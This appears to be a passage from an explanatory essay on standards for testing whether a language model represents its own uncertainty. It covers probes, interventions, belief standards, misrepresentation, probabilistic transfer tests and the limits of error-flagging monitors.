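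### Used for which task?

Harding's use criterion applies to one task at a time and requires that removing the information make the system worse at that task. Yetman objects that tying representations to single tasks makes them explain too little. A map, for example, should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they make one trip.

The difference matters for Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. As Yetman describes, Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". They then added a vector that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost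 every empty square is by then a legal move. Changing the board state at that stage might have little effect, so the model might seem not to represent the board at all if it were tested only on late moves.

An uncertainty signal could likewise go unused during a test. Uncertainty is of little use to a model that must answer every trivia question, so removing the signal might not affect its accuracy. The researchers in the example did better by also testing stated confidence and abstention, but they could still have missed a use, such as deciding whether to search for more information.

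The effect of an intervention also has to fit the content the representation is supposed to carry. If removing information about parts of speech makes a model worse only at telling dogs from horses, then by Yetman's standard the model wasn't using it as information about parts of speech. An intervention on uncertainty that only makes the model incoherent would fail for the same reason. Othello-GPT passed a much stricter test, because the rules of the game determine which moves should change after an intervention.

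### Removing a direction without removing the information

The failed interventions in the example are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers that both record the model's uncertainty, and the probe reads only one. Removing that number would make the probe fail, but later layers could still read the other.

Harding has a condition that deals with this. Nobody knows how later layers decode the information, so Harding treats every plausible successful probe as a stand-in for how they might. An intervention counts as removing the information only if it makes all these probes less certain, as measured by the entropy of their predictions. Suppose two probes each give a 90% chance that the model is unsure, so each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Removing the first number brings one probe to 50%, or 1 bit, but leaves the other at 0.47 bits. By Harding's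 condition, the researchers haven't yet tested whether the model uses the information. (The entropy here measures how sure the probe is. A probe can be very sure that a model is unsure.)

One way to meet the condition is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. This may also remove other information, such as how famous a person is. Harding therefore adds a control condition, which requires probes for those other properties to give about the same predictions before and after the intervention. Which probes count as plausible stand-ins is still an open problem. Harding suggests preferring linear ones and, within each family of probes, the smallest that does equally well.

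Yetman compares such duplicate causes to a grease fire and a lightning strike that burn a house at the same time. Preventing only one would not save the house. Yetman proposes rerunning the model to test each cause in turn, but a third cause could produce the same outcome in both tests. Researchers therefore also have to remove both suspected causes together, as in the error-detection experiment that replaced two of Gemma's hidden states at once.

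If researchers removed all linearly decodable information about the example model's uncertainty and its behavior stayed the same, they would have a much stronger case that the model doesn't use that information. The case would still apply only to the layers, token positions and tasks they had tested.

### Standards for belief

Uncertainty about a claim is a degree of belief in it, so standards for belief also apply. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser extent.

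Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. For degrees of belief, a scoring rule such as the Brier score replaces the count of true beliefs. Coherence means that the beliefs are consistent with one another. If a readout gives a 30% chance that Yokozuna was born in 1966, it should give 70% to the claim that he wasn't and at least 30% to the claim that he was born in the 1960s. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. Use means that the representation affects what the model writes in the way a belief should.

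Herrmann and Levinstein show why accuracy alone is not enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes separated true statements from false ones well, but their data contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently, but a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe would pass that test as well as one that tracked the truth.

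Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 100%. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest using such claims to test calibration. A model could not reasonably be confident of either answer, so a readout of 95% for "even" would be a clear failure.

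Researchers have established only accuracy for the probe in the example. The probe gives one number per question, so they can't check its coherence until they also probe for the model's confidence in particular answers. The trivia questions provide little evidence about uniformity, and the interventions are evidence against use. However, Herrmann and Levinstein warn that use is hard to test because nobody knows the overall procedure by which a model chooses its words. True beliefs would help a model either inform or deceive readers, but it would write different things in each case.

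Two of these standards, accuracy and uniformity, need care when the claim is about uncertainty. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy over reasonableness because truth is easier to check and because true beliefs help explain a model's success. Questions about popular misconceptions would make this test misleading for an uncertainty signal. They acknowledge that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth differently in each subject, but researchers would then struggle to read its beliefs on a new one. Failing the uniformity standard, like failing to transfer between datasets, wouldn't show that the model has no representation of uncertainty.

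### Signals that can be wrong

Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, distinguishes representation from information. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), information is whatever someone can learn from the causal history of an object, so it is always true, whereas a representation can be false. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer can be wrong, because its function is to indicate the temperature.

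Harding wants the criterion because researchers need to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher proposes that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. On this explanation, one part of the network produced a false representation and the rest processed it normally. Harding calls a representation incorrect if, when the rest of the system processes it normally, the system treats the input as having a property the input lacks.

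By this definition, a direction that the model never uses can't misrepresent anything, because the direction's value doesn't affect what the model does. When the probe in the example gives a high score to a wrong answer, the probe's mistake doesn't show that the model is wrong about its own uncertainty.

If the model does use the signal, there are several possible explanations for why it confidently gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. To distinguish between them, researchers can sample more answers to estimate the model's uncertainty independently, read the signal with a probe, and then change the signal to "unsure".

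| Explanation | Further answers | Probe reading | After changing the signal to "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception: the signal is right | Agree | Sure | The model abstains |
| False content: the signal is wrong | Vary | Sure | The model abstains |
| Failed readout by the model: it ignores a correct signal | Vary | Unsure | The model still answers |
| Failed readout by the probe: it measures something the model doesn't use | Vary | Sure | The model still answers |

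Only false content misrepresents the model's uncertainty. A model with a misconception represents how sure it is correctly, even though it is wrong about the world. A correctness label would not distinguish the two cases. To apply the criterion, researchers must therefore say what the signal is supposed to represent.

The table assumes a clean intervention and adequate sampling. If ten answers agree by luck, false content will look like a misconception. A vector that carries willingness to answer could also make the model abstain, so researchers would still need the controls for willingness to answer.

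Yetman doesn't include the ability to misrepresent among the conditions for representation. The usual argument for including it is that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, while someone who drives only on highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. The outcome depends on how the map is used as well as on its accuracy. Yetman adds that knowledge can't be false, yet nobody would conclude that it isn't representational.

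Herrmann and Levinstein also leave the criterion out, but because they consider it redundant for belief, since any state that marks claims as true or false could mark one wrongly. Testing whether the model uses such a state already involves switching it to the wrong value and observing the effect.

Yetman's examples show that false content and failed behaviour don't always occur together, so the table above needs more than one column. But the driver's map can still be wrong about a street the driver never takes, so the examples don't show that a representation could be incapable of error. The example of knowledge is also weak, because we call a state knowledge only if it is true, and the same kind of state could have been a false belief. Researchers may not need to show misrepresentation as a separate condition once they have shown the right kind of use, but testing for it is still a good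 way to check that they know what the signal represents.

### Probability or a rule of thumb

A model could represent how unsure it is without using probabilities. Lippl and colleagues give the example of estimating a car's speed. Let $a$ be a number that is larger when the view is worse. A pedestrian might combine a measurement with the usual speed on the road as follows:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{a}{1+a}\cdot\text{usual speed} + \frac{1}{1+a}\cdot\text{measurement}$$

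If the usual speed is 20 mph and the measurement is 40, the estimate is 30 mph when $a$ is 1 and 25 mph when $a$ is 3. Someone could invent this sensible rule of thumb without knowing any probability theory. It also gives exactly the most probable speed according to Bayes' rule, if speeds vary around the usual one with a variance of 1 and measurement errors have a variance of $a$. We can't tell from the pedestrian's estimates which description is right.

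Lippl and colleagues call this problem model indeterminacy. It arises because researchers can't observe a subject's generative model, meaning its assumptions about how the world produces what it observes. Almost any computation counts as probabilistic under some choice of assumptions. For example, a system that minimises a loss $\ell$ can also be described as maximising a probability:

$$p(y \mid \hat{y}) \propto e^{-\ell(y,\hat{y})}$$

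The same goes for decisions. Suppose a language model abstains whenever an internal signal rises above 2 on some arbitrary scale. A researcher can assign each value of the signal a probability of error so that abstaining above 2 maximises the expected score. The researcher could do this for any threshold, so it is no evidence that the model works with probabilities.

Some researchers avoid the problem by requiring the subject to behave like an ideal observer. Lippl and colleagues object that probabilistic reasoning can start from false assumptions. A pedestrian who has only crossed city streets may reason correctly but misjudge traffic on a country road because they expect the wrong speeds. Optimal behaviour isn't sufficient either, since a flexible enough network can learn the best responses to a single task without using probabilities internally.

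A network designed in probabilistic terms does not necessarily represent uncertainty. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, encodes each input as a probability distribution. But replacing that distribution with another method of preventing overfitting can work about as well, so it may not be functioning as a probability distribution. Similarly, a language model's output layer produces probabilities by design, but a signal in its middle layers might still reflect a rule of thumb.

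### Probabilistic transfer

Lippl and colleagues propose a test with two tasks. Researchers infer the subject's generative model from the first task and use it to predict behaviour on the second, including at levels of uncertainty the subject has not encountered in that task. A subject that uses probabilities should match the predictions without further training, whereas one that uses a rule of thumb would have to learn a new rule for each level of uncertainty.

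In one proposed experiment, people judge the tilt of a grating and can opt out for a small, certain reward. The researchers then remove the opt-out and make one of the two answers worth more than the other. People learn the new rewards under only a limited range of viewing conditions. If they then respond correctly across the full range, they are probably combining the new rewards with probabilities they already had.

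The second task must require a calculation that would be hard to explain unless the subject were using a probability distribution, such as an expected value. If a subject's belief about $x$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of $x^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, and that of $e^x$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$. A subject that had learned these functions only for known values of $x$ would have no reason to add exactly these $\sigma^2$ terms unless it was averaging over the distribution. Finding the most probable value is not a good test, because a system that only added up penalties would give the same answer.

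There is some evidence of this kind for people. Whiteley and Sahani (2008) asked people which of two visual stimuli was shifted further to one side, and attached different rewards to the options. People weighted the rewards by the probabilities almost optimally, although they received no immediate feedback that could have taught them the right choices.

A test for language models could use years of birth. Suppose the first task shows that a model gives Yokozuna's birth year a 60% chance of being 1972, 30% of being 1966 and 10% of being 1970. In the second task, the model loses 3 points for each year its guess is too late and 1 point for each year it is too early. It learns these penalties only from questions about people whose birth years it can give reliably. For Yokozuna, the expected penalty is 6.0 points for guessing 1972, 4.8 for 1970 and 4.0 for 1966. A model that uses its probabilities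 should therefore guess 1966, even though it gives 1972 twice the probability.

For another person, the same model might give 60% to 1972, 30% to 1978 and 10% to 1974. The entropy is the same, 1.30 bits, but the best guess is now 1972. No rule based only on how unsure the model is, such as "when unsure, guess a few years earlier", can produce both answers. To pass, the model would have to retain some information about which years are possible and how likely each is.

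Unlike rats and monkeys, language models are trained on text that includes many worked problems about expected costs, so a model could write out a list of probabilities and do the arithmetic in words. Lippl and colleagues are not looking for such explicit reasoning. Researchers would have to ask for the guess directly, with no written reasoning, and fix their predictions before the second task. To tie the result to a particular signal, they would also need to change that signal and check that the model's choices on both tasks shift as a single new distribution predicts.

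The finding that models barely adjust how often they abstain to the penalty for a mistake is discouraging for this test, because the two tasks differ in things like penalties. But those models only read about the penalties in a prompt. Lippl and colleagues first give the subject a chance to learn the new rewards, so that a failure reflects how it uses its uncertainty rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

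The experiments on belief states come closer, since they recover whole distributions from hidden states and show that changing them affects predictions. But they test only one task, predicting the next symbol.

### Monitors that only need to be accurate

This matters little to an engineer who wants to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The probe in the example does that well, even though the model does not use the probe's direction. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust an AI system without examining its internals, for example if it comes with robust and reliable estimates of uncertainty.

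The monitor must be accurate under the conditions in which people will use it, and an AUROC from a test set doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model gets 5% of 10,000 questions wrong, the monitor flags 400 wrong answers and 950 right ones, so about 30% of its warnings are justified. About 1.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If users ask harder questions and the error rate rises to 25%, about 73% of the warnings are justified, but 6.9% of the unflagged answers are wrong. The monitor separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but an unflagged answer is about six times as likely to be wrong in the second.

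A detector's ability to separate them also changes. In the tests described earlier, which developers published in 2026, some detectors did well on some questions but were close to chance on a new question format or with a smaller model. An engineer should therefore test a monitor on recent questions from real users, at the threshold it will use, and repeat the test whenever the model or its users change.

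Tests of representation can still help predict where a monitor will fail. If a probe mostly tracks a person's fame, it will probably miss errors about celebrities. An engineer who wants to steer a model to be more cautious also needs evidence that the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour.

### Matching claims to tests

Representing uncertainty is also different from having access to that representation. Harding's criteria concern representations in the components of a system, and Yetman notes that a system can have representations without being able to introspect on them. A signal might make a model abstain while the model's stated confidence depends on something else. To claim access, researchers need evidence that the model's reports about its uncertainty depend on the signal and don't merely follow cues visible in the question or the answer.

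Each claim in the table also requires the tests for the claims above it, except that a claim about access doesn't require the tests for probability, because a model could have access to its uncertainty without representing it as probability.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Does the unused probe support it? | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Errors can be predicted from activity" | A good score on new questions, with shuffled labels as a check; for a monitor, a test under conditions of use | Yes, on questions like those tested | Little, apart from how well the result will carry over |
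| "A signal specific to uncertainty exists" | A label closer to uncertainty than correctness is; controls for difficulty, topic and fame; several sources of uncertainty | Not yet, but further tests could | Whether to control for output probability, and how many sources are enough |
| "The model represents its uncertainty" | Interventions that change behaviour in the way the signal's content predicts; a clear account of when the signal would be wrong | No, although a duplicate signal could hide its use | Whether use is strictly necessary, whether it must be use in a particular task, and whether misrepresentation is a separate condition |
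| "It represents it as probability" | Coherent degrees of belief; probabilistic transfer to a new task | No | Whether transfer is necessary, or coherence and good calibration are enough |
| "It has access to its own uncertainty" | Reports that change with the signal while the question and answer stay the same, and that visible cues can't explain | No | Whether this causal link amounts to access, and whether the reports track uncertainty or willingness to stand by an answer |
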